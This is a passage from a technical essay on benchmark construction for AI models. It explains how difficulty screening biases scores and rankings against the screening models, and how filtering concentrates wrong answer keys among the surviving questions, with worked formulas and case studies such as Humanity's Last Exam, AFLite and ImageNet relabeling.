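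Human annotators found both problems when they reviewed 354 questions. They judged 76% of the questions valid, and the first author made the final decisions. Of the 86 errors, 30 came from outdated or incorrect data, 24 from ambiguous descriptions and 19 from facts the model had distorted or invented. For example, the database recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, and the model wrote that the organism produced it. The share of valid questions is uncertain because pairs of annotators agreed on only 76% of the questions they had both judged.

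Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the 268 valid questions, answering 20% correctly. It identified the right entity 86% of the time, and most of its failures came from recalling the figures incorrectly. The models seem to have answered without tools, so the 20% is weak evidence of how hard the questions would be for a model that can look things up.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the screen on the same generated questions with a second model, Llama 4 Maverick. The original screening model, gpt-oss-120b, had kept 113 questions and Llama kept 193, with 89 in common. All 89 had identical keys under both screens, but the screen never changes a key, so this match is not evidence that the keys are right.

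The Llama screen kept 78.8% of the questions that gpt-oss-120b kept, but the gpt-oss-120b screen kept only 46% of the questions that Llama kept. The choice of screening model clearly affects which questions end up in the benchmark, as well as the difficulty threshold that Lee and colleagues say it adjusts.

Some kinds of mathematics allow a cleaner version of this approach, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Lai and colleagues had a model propose an integral together with its solution, and a program differentiated the solution to see whether it gave back the original function. One of their problems was

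$$\int \frac{e^x(2x+1)-1}{2\sqrt{x}}\,dx$$

The answer is $\sqrt{x}\,(e^x-1)$ plus a constant, which anyone can confirm with the product rule. Over three rounds of training, between 4.6% and 8.7% of the candidates were valid problems that had verified answers but that the solver never got right. The solver was a small model, though, so these problems are not necessarily hard for frontier models.

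A computed answer key can still depend on how a reader interprets the question. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a set of generated engineering problems that are checked for this. Two reference calculations must agree to one part in a million, and for the harder tier, every alternative reading of the wording must also give nearly the same answer.

### An expert's written solution

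Many questions have answers that no program can compute and no model reliably finds, so the benchmark builder has to rely on a person. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, asks contributors for a rationale. The rationale shows that someone has an argument for the answer, and another expert can check that argument even if no model has solved the question.

For their test sets, Woodward and colleagues collected 962 problems with human-written solutions from textbooks, courses and papers, and 813 passed the quality review. They treated the human solutions as valid and did not require GPT-5 to solve the problems, so the sets can include problems that GPT-5 cannot solve. However, Gemini converted each problem to the required format, and no independent solver checked for errors introduced by the conversion.

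Experts also submit flawed questions. *Soohak* (2026), a research-level mathematics benchmark curated by mathematicians, rejected some submissions because they had logical flaws, missing assumptions or no unique answer. It reused some of these to test whether models detect that a question has no well-defined answer. Catching such flaws depends on reviewers, who can also miss them.

### Agreement between independent solvers

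If a question has no trusted answer key, the builder can have several models solve it and accept an answer they agree on. Reflection AI used a version of this to check existing keys, accepting a question only if several independent solvers agreed. Agreement shows that other solvers can reproduce an answer, but how likely that answer is to be right depends on how often solvers give the same wrong answer.

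Suppose two solvers each have a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, independently of each other. If both are wrong, let $c$ be the chance that they give the same wrong answer. Then

$$\text{chance that an agreed answer is right} = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2c}$$

| Chance that each solver is right | $c$ = 1% | $c$ = 33% | $c$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
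| 50% | 99% | 75% | 63% |
| 10% | 55% | 4% | 2% |

Agreement between attempts is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right on easy questions, but very weak evidence on hard multiple-choice ones. Exact-answer questions are safer only if wrong attempts tend to give different answers. In the toy question, four of the five wrong attempts gave 21, so $c$ is 68% and an answer that two attempts agree on is right only about 35% of the time.

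The 60% column is realistic for multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. Picking strong models from different developers is therefore not enough to make their errors independent.

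*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Numerical estimates have a similar problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models tend to miss the same estimation questions in the same direction. On one dataset, pooling 15 models did not reduce this shared error, though it would have reduced independent errors by a factor of nearly four. Removing the questions with suspect answer keys changed the average error only slightly, so wrong keys were not the main cause.

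Shared errors can also make a builder discard good questions, because the diagnosis step described above would flag a correct key as wrong. If the builder instead replaces the key with the answer the models agree on, a better model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

### The band between two models

Requiring one model to succeed and another to fail affects what the benchmark measures, because it keeps only questions that are too hard for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. Suppose a pool has ten questions, numbered from easiest to hardest. A weak screening model solves questions 1 to 4, and a strong one solves 1 to 7. If the builder keeps only questions that the weak model fails and the strong model has verified, 5, 6 and 7 remain.

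| Model | Questions solved | Score on the pool | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak screening model | 1–4 | 40% | 0% |
| Another model | 1–6 | 60% | 67% |
| Strong verifying model | 1–7 | 70% | 100% |
| Newer model | 1–9 | 90% | 100% |

Filtering widens the gap between the weak and strong models from 30 points to 100 and hides the newer model's real improvement. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the general point that a score may barely change when a model improves in a range of difficulty where the benchmark has few questions. Here the builder removed every question outside a narrow range of difficulty, so the benchmark mainly measures the gap between the two models used to choose the questions.

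With real models, the band has gradual edges. Suppose the two models' abilities are two units apart and each gets one attempt. Under the one-parameter formula from item response theory, if a question's difficulty is halfway between those abilities, there is a 53% chance that the weak model fails it and the strong model solves it. The chance falls to 12% for a question three units harder or easier.

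The band can be useful when the builder wants to measure the gap. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* to test whether reinforcement learning lets small open models solve problems they couldn't solve before. The researchers started with 53,682 math problems and kept some that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times. To rule out wrong answer keys, they then kept only problems where o4-mini-high or GPT-5 Mini, given two attempts each, matched the key at least once.

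Finally, they gave each small model 1,024 attempts per problem. This left 181 problems that at least one of the models never solved, including 41 that none of the 11 base models solved. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts is unlikely to have a pass rate above about 0.3%. The benchmark suits its purpose, but it would be a poor way to rank frontier models, because two older models had together already solved every problem.

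Verifying answers with the best available model seriously limits a frontier benchmark, because that model will start with a high score. Using many attempts helps, since a model that solves a question once in 100 tries still has a pass rate of only about 1% on it. Computed answers and expert solutions avoid this problem altogether because neither requires a model to solve the question.

Reflection AI's rule for selecting web-search training questions also sets no upper limit on difficulty. It keeps a question if the strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 percentage points above the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. A question that both models always fail can therefore stay, and the builder needs separate checks of the answer key to tell whether the question is hard or broken.

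## How screening changes scores and rankings

A difficulty screen leaves a set of questions that particular models failed on particular attempts. Scores on that set depend partly on which models were used and on luck in those attempts, even if every answer key is right. Because some of the failures were bad luck, the screening models usually do better on the finished test than they did in the screen, but they are still at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it.

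### Fresh attempts at failed questions

Suppose a builder gives a model $k$ attempts at each question, keeps the questions on which every attempt fails, and later runs the same model once more on the survivors. A question with pass rate $p$ survives with probability $(1-p)^k$, so some questions that the model can often solve get through. If E stands for the average over the question pool, the model's expected score on the fresh run is

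$$\text{fresh score} = \frac{E[p(1-p)^k]}{E[(1-p)^k]}$$

The denominator is the share of questions that survive, and the numerator is the share that survive and that the model then solves.

For example, suppose a model can never solve 50 of the questions in a pool of 100 and solves each of the other 50 half the time. Its score without screening is 25%. One screening attempt removes about 25 of the solvable questions, leaving about 75 questions in the pool. On a fresh run, the model solves 12.5 of those 75 on average, or 16.7%. After four screening attempts, only about three solvable questions remain, and the fresh score is 2.9%.

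A builder who recorded 0% during the screen and 16.7% at release for the same model would be seeing regression to the mean, in which a group selected partly for bad luck does better the next time.

The size of the effect depends on how the pass rates are spread out. All the pools below have an average pass rate of 25%.

| Pass rates in the pool | No screen | One screening attempt | Four attempts | Sixteen attempts |
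|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on every question | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Smooth spread, mostly low | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Half at 0%, half at 50% | 25% | 16.7% | 2.9% | under 0.001% |
| Three quarters at 0%, a quarter at 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The smooth spread is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3, for which the fresh score is $1/(4+k)$.)

In the first pool, the model is equally likely to fail any question, so the screen discards questions at random and the model's score never falls. In the last pool, the model gets the same result every time it tries a given question, so one attempt at each is enough to find all the questions it can solve.

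With one screening attempt, the formula simplifies. If $\bar p$ is the average pass rate and $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the pass rates across questions, then $E[p(1-p)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p)$. Dividing by $1-\bar p$ gives

$$\text{fresh score} = \bar p - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-\bar p}$$

In the half-and-half pool the variance is 0.0625, so the score drops by 0.0625/0.75, or 8.3 points.

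### The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam

This kind of selection helps explain why the screening models scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues published these scores at launch:

| Model | Used in the screen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
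| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

Some of these points come from guessing. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so a model that failed every exact-answer question and picked options at random would score up to 4.8% on average. Four of the models in the table scored less than that. The comparison is rough because questions with more than five options lower the figure, and Phan and colleagues note that models can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions.

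Screening can produce scores below chance. If a screening model consistently picks the same wrong option, the question tends to pass the screen, and the model will probably pick that option again on the finished exam. Grok 2 was not one of the screening models, so its low score may mean that it picks many of the same wrong options as they do.

Phan and colleagues warn about small score changes near zero on this exam. The main problem is that the screen defined zero by the failures of a few models. A new model could therefore score several points higher than GPT-4o just because it fails different questions, without being better overall. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since with 2,500 questions it is only about 0.3 points for GPT-4o's score.

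The launch scores can't show how large this effect was, because there are no scores on an unscreened pool to compare them with. The o3-mini model's lead over o1 may come from greater ability, from o1's use in the screening, or from the different set of questions.

### The handicap on a screening model

The disadvantage is easiest to see without luck, when each model solves the same questions on every run. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 questions, including 50 that both solve. A builder who screens on A keeps the 40 questions that A fails. A scores 0% on them, while B solves 10 and scores 25%, even though the two models score the same on the full pool. If the builder screened on B instead, A would score 25% and B would score 0%.

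A better model can also end up last after screening. If A solves 70 of 100 questions and B solves 60, including 50 that A also solves, then removing the questions A solves leaves 30. B solves 10 of these and scores 33%, while A scores 0%.

If A and B each solve 60 of the 100 questions, B's advantage depends on how many questions both solve.

| Questions both models solve | B's score on A's failures |
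|---|---|
| 60 | 0% |
| 55 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 36 | 60% |

In the last row, the two models' successes are statistically independent, so B scores 60% after screening, the same as on the full pool.

The earlier formula extends to this case. If $p$ is the screening model's pass rate on a question and $q$ is another model's, then after one screening attempt

$$\text{other model's score} = \bar q - \frac{\text{Cov}(p,q)}{1-\bar p}$$

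The covariance, $\text{Cov}(p,q)$, is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. When both models have the same average and the same variance, subtracting one formula from the other gives the handicap:

$$\text{handicap} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(p)}{1-\bar p}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' pass rates across the pool. For A and B, $\rho$ is about 0.58 and the variance is 0.24, which gives the 25 points found above. Two models with perfectly correlated pass rates lose the same amount, so neither has a handicap.

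Lee and colleagues screened the same generated web-research questions twice, once with gpt-oss-120b and once with Llama 4 Maverick, and the results show this with real models. Here, a model passes a question if it did too well on the question for its own screen to keep it. Llama 4 Maverick then passes 21% of the questions kept by the gpt-oss-120b screen, and gpt-oss-120b passes 54% of those kept by the Llama screen. Each model scores 0% on the benchmark it screened and so ranks below the other there, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the full pool.

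Keeping the questions that a model solves has the opposite effect. If the builder keeps only the 60 questions that A solved, A scores 100% and B scores 83%. Woodward and colleagues kept physics problems that GPT-5 had solved and expected this to favor GPT-5's model family in an evaluation. They considered the effect negligible for their purpose, which was to train other models.

### How AFLite filters a test

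The first large experiment on these effects used AFLite, which automates a difficulty screen for tests with a fixed set of labels. Earlier work had applied it to training and test data together. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter evaluation data separately:

1. Partly train the screening model on a small sample of the training examples, then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers, called a representation.
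2. Pick a random part of the training set and train a simple classifier to predict labels from the representations. Do this many times with different random parts.
3. Have each classifier predict the labels of the remaining training examples and of all the evaluation examples.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that are correct.
5. Remove the evaluation examples whose scores reach a threshold, along with a limited number of the most predictable training examples.
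6. Repeat with what is left, and stop when a round removes few training examples or the training set reaches a target size.

For instance, with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.75, an evaluation example that 16 label correctly scores 0.8 and is removed. An example that only 14 label correctly scores 0.7 and stays for the next round.

The predictability score resembles a pass rate, but it comes from many simple classifiers that use the screening model's representations, not from the model's answers. The classifiers are never trained on the evaluation examples, so the filter can't learn those examples' labels.

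### Rankings after filtering

Phang and colleagues tested 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used each model in turn as the screening model, or "adversary", and then evaluated all 18 on the filtered test. They trained the copies they evaluated separately from the copies used for filtering, and averaged results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

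The experiments used four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

The filter did find harder examples. Stronger screening models generally produced lower scores for every model, including those that had nothing to do with the filter. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Chance is 33% with three labels. (The filter also kept a disproportionate share of examples on which human annotators disagreed.)

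The models' ranking changed with the screening model, even when the researchers ignored cases where the screening and tested models were related. Strong screening models scrambled the order on MNLI and SNLI. On the two commonsense sets, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues give a fairly benign explanation for much of this. After strong filtering, most of the remaining examples are so hard that models perform near chance, so a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On MNLI and SNLI, the filtered scores fell between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 examples remained, each score would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points, while the average gap between neighboring models, with 18 models spread over ten points, would be only about 0.6 points.

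The narrow range is only part of this explanation. All the models except the weakest, 17 in total, already scored within about 12 points of each other on the full MNLI set and 6 points on SNLI. The filtered tests are noisier mainly because they have fewer examples and because a result is less predictable when a model is right 40% of the time than when it is right 90%.

When a test was filtered with a model's own base model, the pretrained model it was built from, the model usually ranked several places lower than on the full dataset. The weakest models had no room to fall, and no model rose. Noise should move a mid-ranked model up about as often as down, so this pattern is good evidence that filtering with a model's own base puts that model at a disadvantage.

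On three of the datasets, the weakest models instead did slightly better as the screening models got stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues suggest is that weak models share simple rules of thumb. Screening with a weak model keeps the examples that break those rules, and other weak models then do worse than chance on them. A stronger screening model gets many of those examples right, so the filter removes them. If this is correct, screening also handicaps models that share the screening model's weaknesses but have a different base.

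### Tests that people wrote against a model

Phang and colleagues also trained their models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI, a sentence-pair test like MNLI. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third.

On the second and third rounds, most models scored close to chance, about 33%, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, which means it chose wrong labels more often than random guessing would. One would expect this if the writers had searched for its particular mistakes, whereas ordinary difficulty would leave its score near chance.

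Results on AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension test that people wrote in a similar way, also hinted at a handicap for the models the writers had tried to fool. However, only two of those models were among the 18 in the study, which Phang and colleagues say is too few for strong conclusions. They advise against using a screening model to measure how difficult the resulting test is, because that model's score will exaggerate the difficulty for other models.

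The direction of these results probably carries over to frontier models, but the size may not. The models tested were small and each learned a single task from labeled examples, whereas frontier models answer varied questions with long reasoning traces.

### Newer tests that found little bias

Two more recent projects checked whether the models that helped build a benchmark had an unfair advantage or disadvantage on it. Neither found clear evidence of bias, but neither screened questions by keeping the ones that models failed.

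*AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates tests of secure programming. Language models write a specification for a web application, tests of whether it works, and attacks that probe it for security flaws. The researchers built 40 scenarios with GPT-5 running the pipeline and sample solutions from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder. They then built 40 more with entirely different models (Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Grok 4).

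They ran these eight models and six others on both sets. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.93 for working programs and 0.91 for programs that were also secure. Since one set might be harder than the other, they used the six other models to fit a line predicting a model's score on one set from its score on the other. Neither group of builder models deviated systematically from this line.

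This is good evidence that replacing the builders barely changes the overall ranking. It is weaker evidence about the handicap, because the pipeline didn't remove scenarios that its models could solve. It discarded a scenario if none of the sample solutions passed the functional tests after revision, so any selection probably favored the builders.

The six control models weren't fully neutral either. Two are Claude models, two are Qwen, one is GPT and one is Gemini, and each of these families helped build one of the two sets. A bias that affected whole families could therefore shift the line itself and be hard to see. The models also ranged from Qwen2.5 7B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the rank correlation could stay high even if a few gained or lost several points.

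The other project is *JMedEthicBench*, a test of medical ethics in Japanese by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026). They started with 3,350 harmful requests, ran five models on them, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Refusing is the right response, so this filter selected requests on which these models did well. Any bias should raise the scores of these models' families.

The researchers then compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). On a ten-point safety scale, the first group averaged about 7.3 and the second 6.2. The difference was not significant in a rank test ($p = 0.30$), but a bootstrap estimate of the gap ranged from 0.03 to 2.11 points, just excluding zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power. With only three models from other families, the data are compatible with no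 bias or with a large one.

They argue that the gap reflects real differences in safety training. The Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8 and account for the whole gap. The other eight models from the families used for filtering averaged 5.96, slightly below the outside group. The safety training explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that the filter also helped Claude and GPT. The filter may have had little influence anyway, because it used single requests, while the final test uses conversations of several turns.

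Another of their results does point to a family effect. After adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on those written by models from other families. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. Perhaps a model is good at finding arguments that work on other models in its family, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

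### Benchmarks selected against named models

MathArena, a platform that evaluates language models on mathematics, has a benchmark called Apex that comes much closer to screening purely on model failure. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the builders ran the frontier models of August 2025 on difficult problems from 2025 competitions. The 12 problems that every tested model failed became Apex. The Apex Shortlist is a second set of 48 problems that at least one tested model failed.

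By May 2026, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. The lower score on Apex suggests that its stricter screen found harder problems. But the rise from zero to 80% overstates the progress over those nine months, because problems were selected for Apex only if the models in the screen failed to solve them. Those August 2025 models would probably have scored above zero if run again, and a model from the same period that wasn't in the screen might have scored higher still.

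Apex is also too small to rank models with similar scores, since each problem is worth 8.3 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the same warning about its proof-writing competitions, which have 6 to 12 problems.

The platform's builders also describe cases where a model scored too low because of details such as its settings or tools. In an ordinary evaluation, correcting the setup fixes the score. After a screen, questions the model failed because of its setup are still in the benchmark, so its score jumps when someone later runs it properly.

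OpenAI used GPT-4's failures to select the short factual questions in SimpleQA (2024), which may put its own models at a disadvantage compared with those of other developers. ZeroBench (2025) is a set of 100 visual puzzles on which all 20 models in its first evaluation scored zero. For both benchmarks, scores on the finished questions can't show whether a gap between models comes from how the questions were selected or from a real difference in ability. Separating the two would require results on questions that the builders collected without regard to model failures.

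The more recent *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which is unrelated to MathArena's Apex, started with a pool of 599 tasks on which frontier models already scored high. It sorted the tasks into groups called worlds and considered only worlds with at least 16 approved tasks. For each of these, it averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the world's 16 hardest tasks. The ten worlds with the lowest averages became the benchmark.

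This procedure selects the 16 hardest tasks in a world and the ten hardest worlds, and both selections partly reflect bad luck in the models' runs. Averaging over three models and 16 tasks should keep the effect of luck on the choice of worlds small, so the screening models' scores probably rise less on a fresh run than they would after a screen of individual tasks.

Screening with the average pass rate of several models also reduces each model's handicap. If the $M$ screening models are equally good and their pass rates are equally correlated with each other and with an outside model's, each has about $1/M$ of the handicap it would have if it screened alone.

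Keeping only the questions that every screening model fails does not divide the handicap in this way. In the example with A and B, this rule leaves 30 questions, and both models score zero on them. A third model that also solves 60 of the original 100, including 6 of these 30, scores 20%.

### When the handicap is large

The handicap formula shows that the handicap depends partly on how much the models overlap in the problems they solve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, so the handicap should be smaller among frontier models than among weaker ones. It should be larger between models with different strengths, such as one that knows many obscure facts and one that is better at long calculations.

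The screening model's consistency also matters. In the half-and-half pool from the start of this section, an equally good model with uncorrelated pass rates would score 25% after any number of screening attempts. The screening model would score 16.7% after one attempt and 2.9% after four, so its disadvantage would grow from about 8 percentage points to 22. Extra attempts remove more of the questions that the screening model can sometimes answer but happened to miss, but they also tie the benchmark more closely to that model's failures.

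The handicap can be very large when the pool is easy. Suppose two models each solve 90 of 100 questions, including 85 that both solve. Removing the questions that one model solves leaves ten, and the other model solves five of these. The handicap is 50 points, twice as large as in the first example, even though these two models get the same result on more questions (90 instead of 80). This is a concern for benchmark builders who start from pools that frontier models have nearly saturated.

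When people write questions against a model and find a weakness, they can keep targeting it. Unless reviewers reject the resulting questions, this can make the model's handicap larger than any calculated from a fixed pool of questions.

As models improve, the handicap matters less for measuring progress over long periods. On Humanity's Last Exam, the particular questions the original screening models failed could explain only a small part of the rise in the top score since launch, but they could matter more for the order of the closely spaced entries below it. If newer models from the screening models' developers have inherited some of the same weaknesses, another developer's model could rank a place or two higher without being any better.

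## Why wrong answer keys collect among the hard questions

As the mistyped key in the toy question showed, a wrong answer key can make an easy question look hard, so a difficulty screen keeps the question. The same screen removes many correctly keyed questions because models get credit for solving them. Questions with wrong keys therefore tend to make up a larger share of the finished benchmark than of the question pool.

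An error in an answer key can be a wrong answer, an answer nobody could defend, or a question too flawed to have one right answer. Any of these will usually cause a competent model's answer to be marked wrong.

### How fast the share grows

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. About 95% of those 50 survive the screen, or 47.5 on average. If the screening models solve 80% of the 950 correctly keyed questions, the other 190 also survive, and 20% of the survivors have wrong keys. If the models solve 98%, only 19 correctly keyed questions survive, and about 71% of the survivors have wrong keys.

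Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this relation as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where

- $\theta$ is the share of survivors with wrong keys;
- $\pi$ is the share of the whole pool with wrong keys (not the number 3.14);
- $c$ is the share of wrongly keyed questions that survive;
- $f$ is the share of all questions that survive.

In a pool of $N$ questions, $N\pi c$ have wrong keys and survive. Dividing by the total number of survivors, $Nf$, gives $\theta = \pi c / f$. In the 80% case, $f$ is 0.2375, so $\theta = 0.05 \times 0.95 / 0.2375 = 0.20$.

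| Correctly keyed questions that models solve | Correctly keyed survivors | Wrongly keyed survivors | Share of survivors with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 98% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% |
| 99.5% | 4.75 | 47.5 | 91% |

Every row of the table starts with the same 50 wrong keys. Using a more capable screening model, or giving the same model more attempts, moves the benchmark down the table, so the builders who screen most strictly have the most reason to worry about wrong answer keys.

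Since $c$ is at most 1, $\theta$ is at most $\pi/f$. If a builder keeps a tenth of a pool in which 2% of the keys are wrong, at most 20% of the kept keys can be wrong.

Screening removes some questions whose wrong keys come from mistakes that models also make. In the toy question, a key of 21 matches half the attempts, so the question is removed. Screening keeps most questions whose wrong keys come from typing errors or unstated assumptions. Guesses on multiple-choice questions also match some wrong keys, which lowers $c$.

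### Wrong labels among images that classifiers miss

Measuring this effect requires knowing which keys are wrong across the whole pool, including on questions the screen removed. That information is rare for text benchmarks, but it exists for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two separate groups of people have relabeled its 50,000 validation images. For the newer relabeling, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. An original label is wrong if its class isn't among the boxed objects. By this standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. (The older relabeling, ReaL, gives 15.7%, and the two agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images.)

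Guo, a researcher at Meta, ran 103 public image classifiers on these photographs and applied hundreds of different screens. The classifiers came from three families:

- 67 trained on ImageNet's labels, of which 66 went into the main analysis;
- 22 that learned to match images with text;
- 14 that learned from much larger image collections and then adapted to ImageNet.

About a quarter of the images remained when the filter kept only those that one standard classifier, ResNet-50, failed on, and 28% of these had a wrong label. When it kept only images that all 66 classifiers failed on, 1,892 remained, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects from ImageNet's classes. Only 11% were the kind of image a difficulty filter is supposed to find, a correctly labeled image of a single object for which no classifier named a class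 that was present.

Chance explains very little of this. On eight new crops of each surviving image, the classifiers gave the original label only 0.7% of the time.

Based on the counts, about 21% of the wrongly labeled images survived the strictest screen, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. That is far below the 95% in the worked example, probably because classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels also learn some of its labeling mistakes. Most of the surviving images were still wrongly labeled, because correctly labeled images were much less likely to survive.

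Guo also ranked the images by the 66 classifiers' confidence in the original label, a common way to find labeling errors. Guo took as many of the lowest-ranked images as the screen had selected. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also in the screen's set. Someone using the screen to collect hard images would therefore end up with mostly the same images as someone looking for labels to fix.

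### Predicting the error share, and where the prediction fails

The error share rose in a regular way as fewer images survived. For screens that become stricter by adding more classifiers, Guo's fitted curve is approximately

$$\theta \approx 1.48\,\pi f^{-0.42}$$

Each time the share of survivors halves, the error share grows by a factor of about 1.34. When one classifier is given more views of each image, the error share grows faster, by a factor of 1.49 per halving.

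ImageNet-D, a benchmark of computer-generated images, kept images that four models failed. The same rule keeps 10.8% of ImageNet's own photographs. The rounded formula then gives $1.48 \times 0.111 \times 0.108^{-0.42}$, or about 42%, compared with a measured share of 41.4%.

Guo fitted the curve using only the 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, then tested it on screens made from the other two families. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for each family, compared with 29 points or more when assuming that every wrongly labeled image survives or that screening changes nothing. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one type of classifier, but all these tests used the same photographs. Results on other images and with other screening rules were more mixed.

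| Screen | Images that survive | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |

On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs collected in the same way as the original, the curve was accurate for a mild screen but far too low for the strictest one. It was also too low for strict screens on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, but the best classifiers make so few real mistakes that about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest screens were mislabeled. As in the bottom rows of the table of 1,000 questions, a low error rate in the pool can still leave a high one among the remaining items when models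 solve nearly everything else.

The predicted share of wrong labels was much too high for ImageNet-A's rule. That rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which makes it more likely to pick the listed label, whether that label is right or wrong. Fewer images survive, but the screen doesn't become more selective for errors. With all 1,000 classes available, 28% of the surviving images had wrong labels, within four percentage points of the prediction. The same may be true of multiple-choice exams, since a short list of options also makes it easier to match a wrong key.

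The curve is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new benchmark, but before relying on it, a builder would have to check a sample of the questions that remain after filtering.

### Benchmarks with little or no enrichment

Applying a benchmark's screening rule to ImageNet is different from checking the benchmark itself, because many builders clean up their questions after screening. One annotator checked 200 images from the released ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the annotator could judge, 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5 to 16%). The rate for ImageNet as a whole is 11.1%, so wrong labels were not measurably more common in ImageNet-A. After the screen, ImageNet-A's builders had people select clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many bad labels. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because the annotator marked the other 60 images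 as unclear, and the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on how those are counted.

Visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, shows a similar contrast. VQA v2, an older benchmark, collected ten human answers per question. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. In VQA v2, 19% of all questions had a disputed answer. Among the questions that all six tested models failed, 66% did, but in AdVQA, whose question writers tried to fool a model, only 10.5% did. Guo suggests this may be because AdVQA's builders had also removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

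ImageNet-Hard shows that cleaning can leave many errors behind. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy. Guo matched most of the images that came from ImageNet to their originals and found that none of the accepted answers was correct for 32% of them.

Correcting those labels changed the results surprisingly little. On the images that contained at least one of ImageNet's classes, the best classifier's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3% when only the classes actually present counted as correct. It gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right, because they had matched wrong labels. No classifier in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

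So a benchmark can have many wrong keys and still rank models in roughly the right order. But the small change in accuracy depends on models matching wrong keys fairly often. On exams that ask for an exact answer, a model is much less likely to match a wrong key, so corrections should raise scores more.

### Failures caused by bad labels and bad tests

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, found the same problem while collecting training data. They used existing annotations to generate pairs of yes-or-no questions about images, and kept the pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, got wrong. One of the researchers checked 100 of these failures by hand and found that 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a wrong stored label, and 18 were ambiguous.

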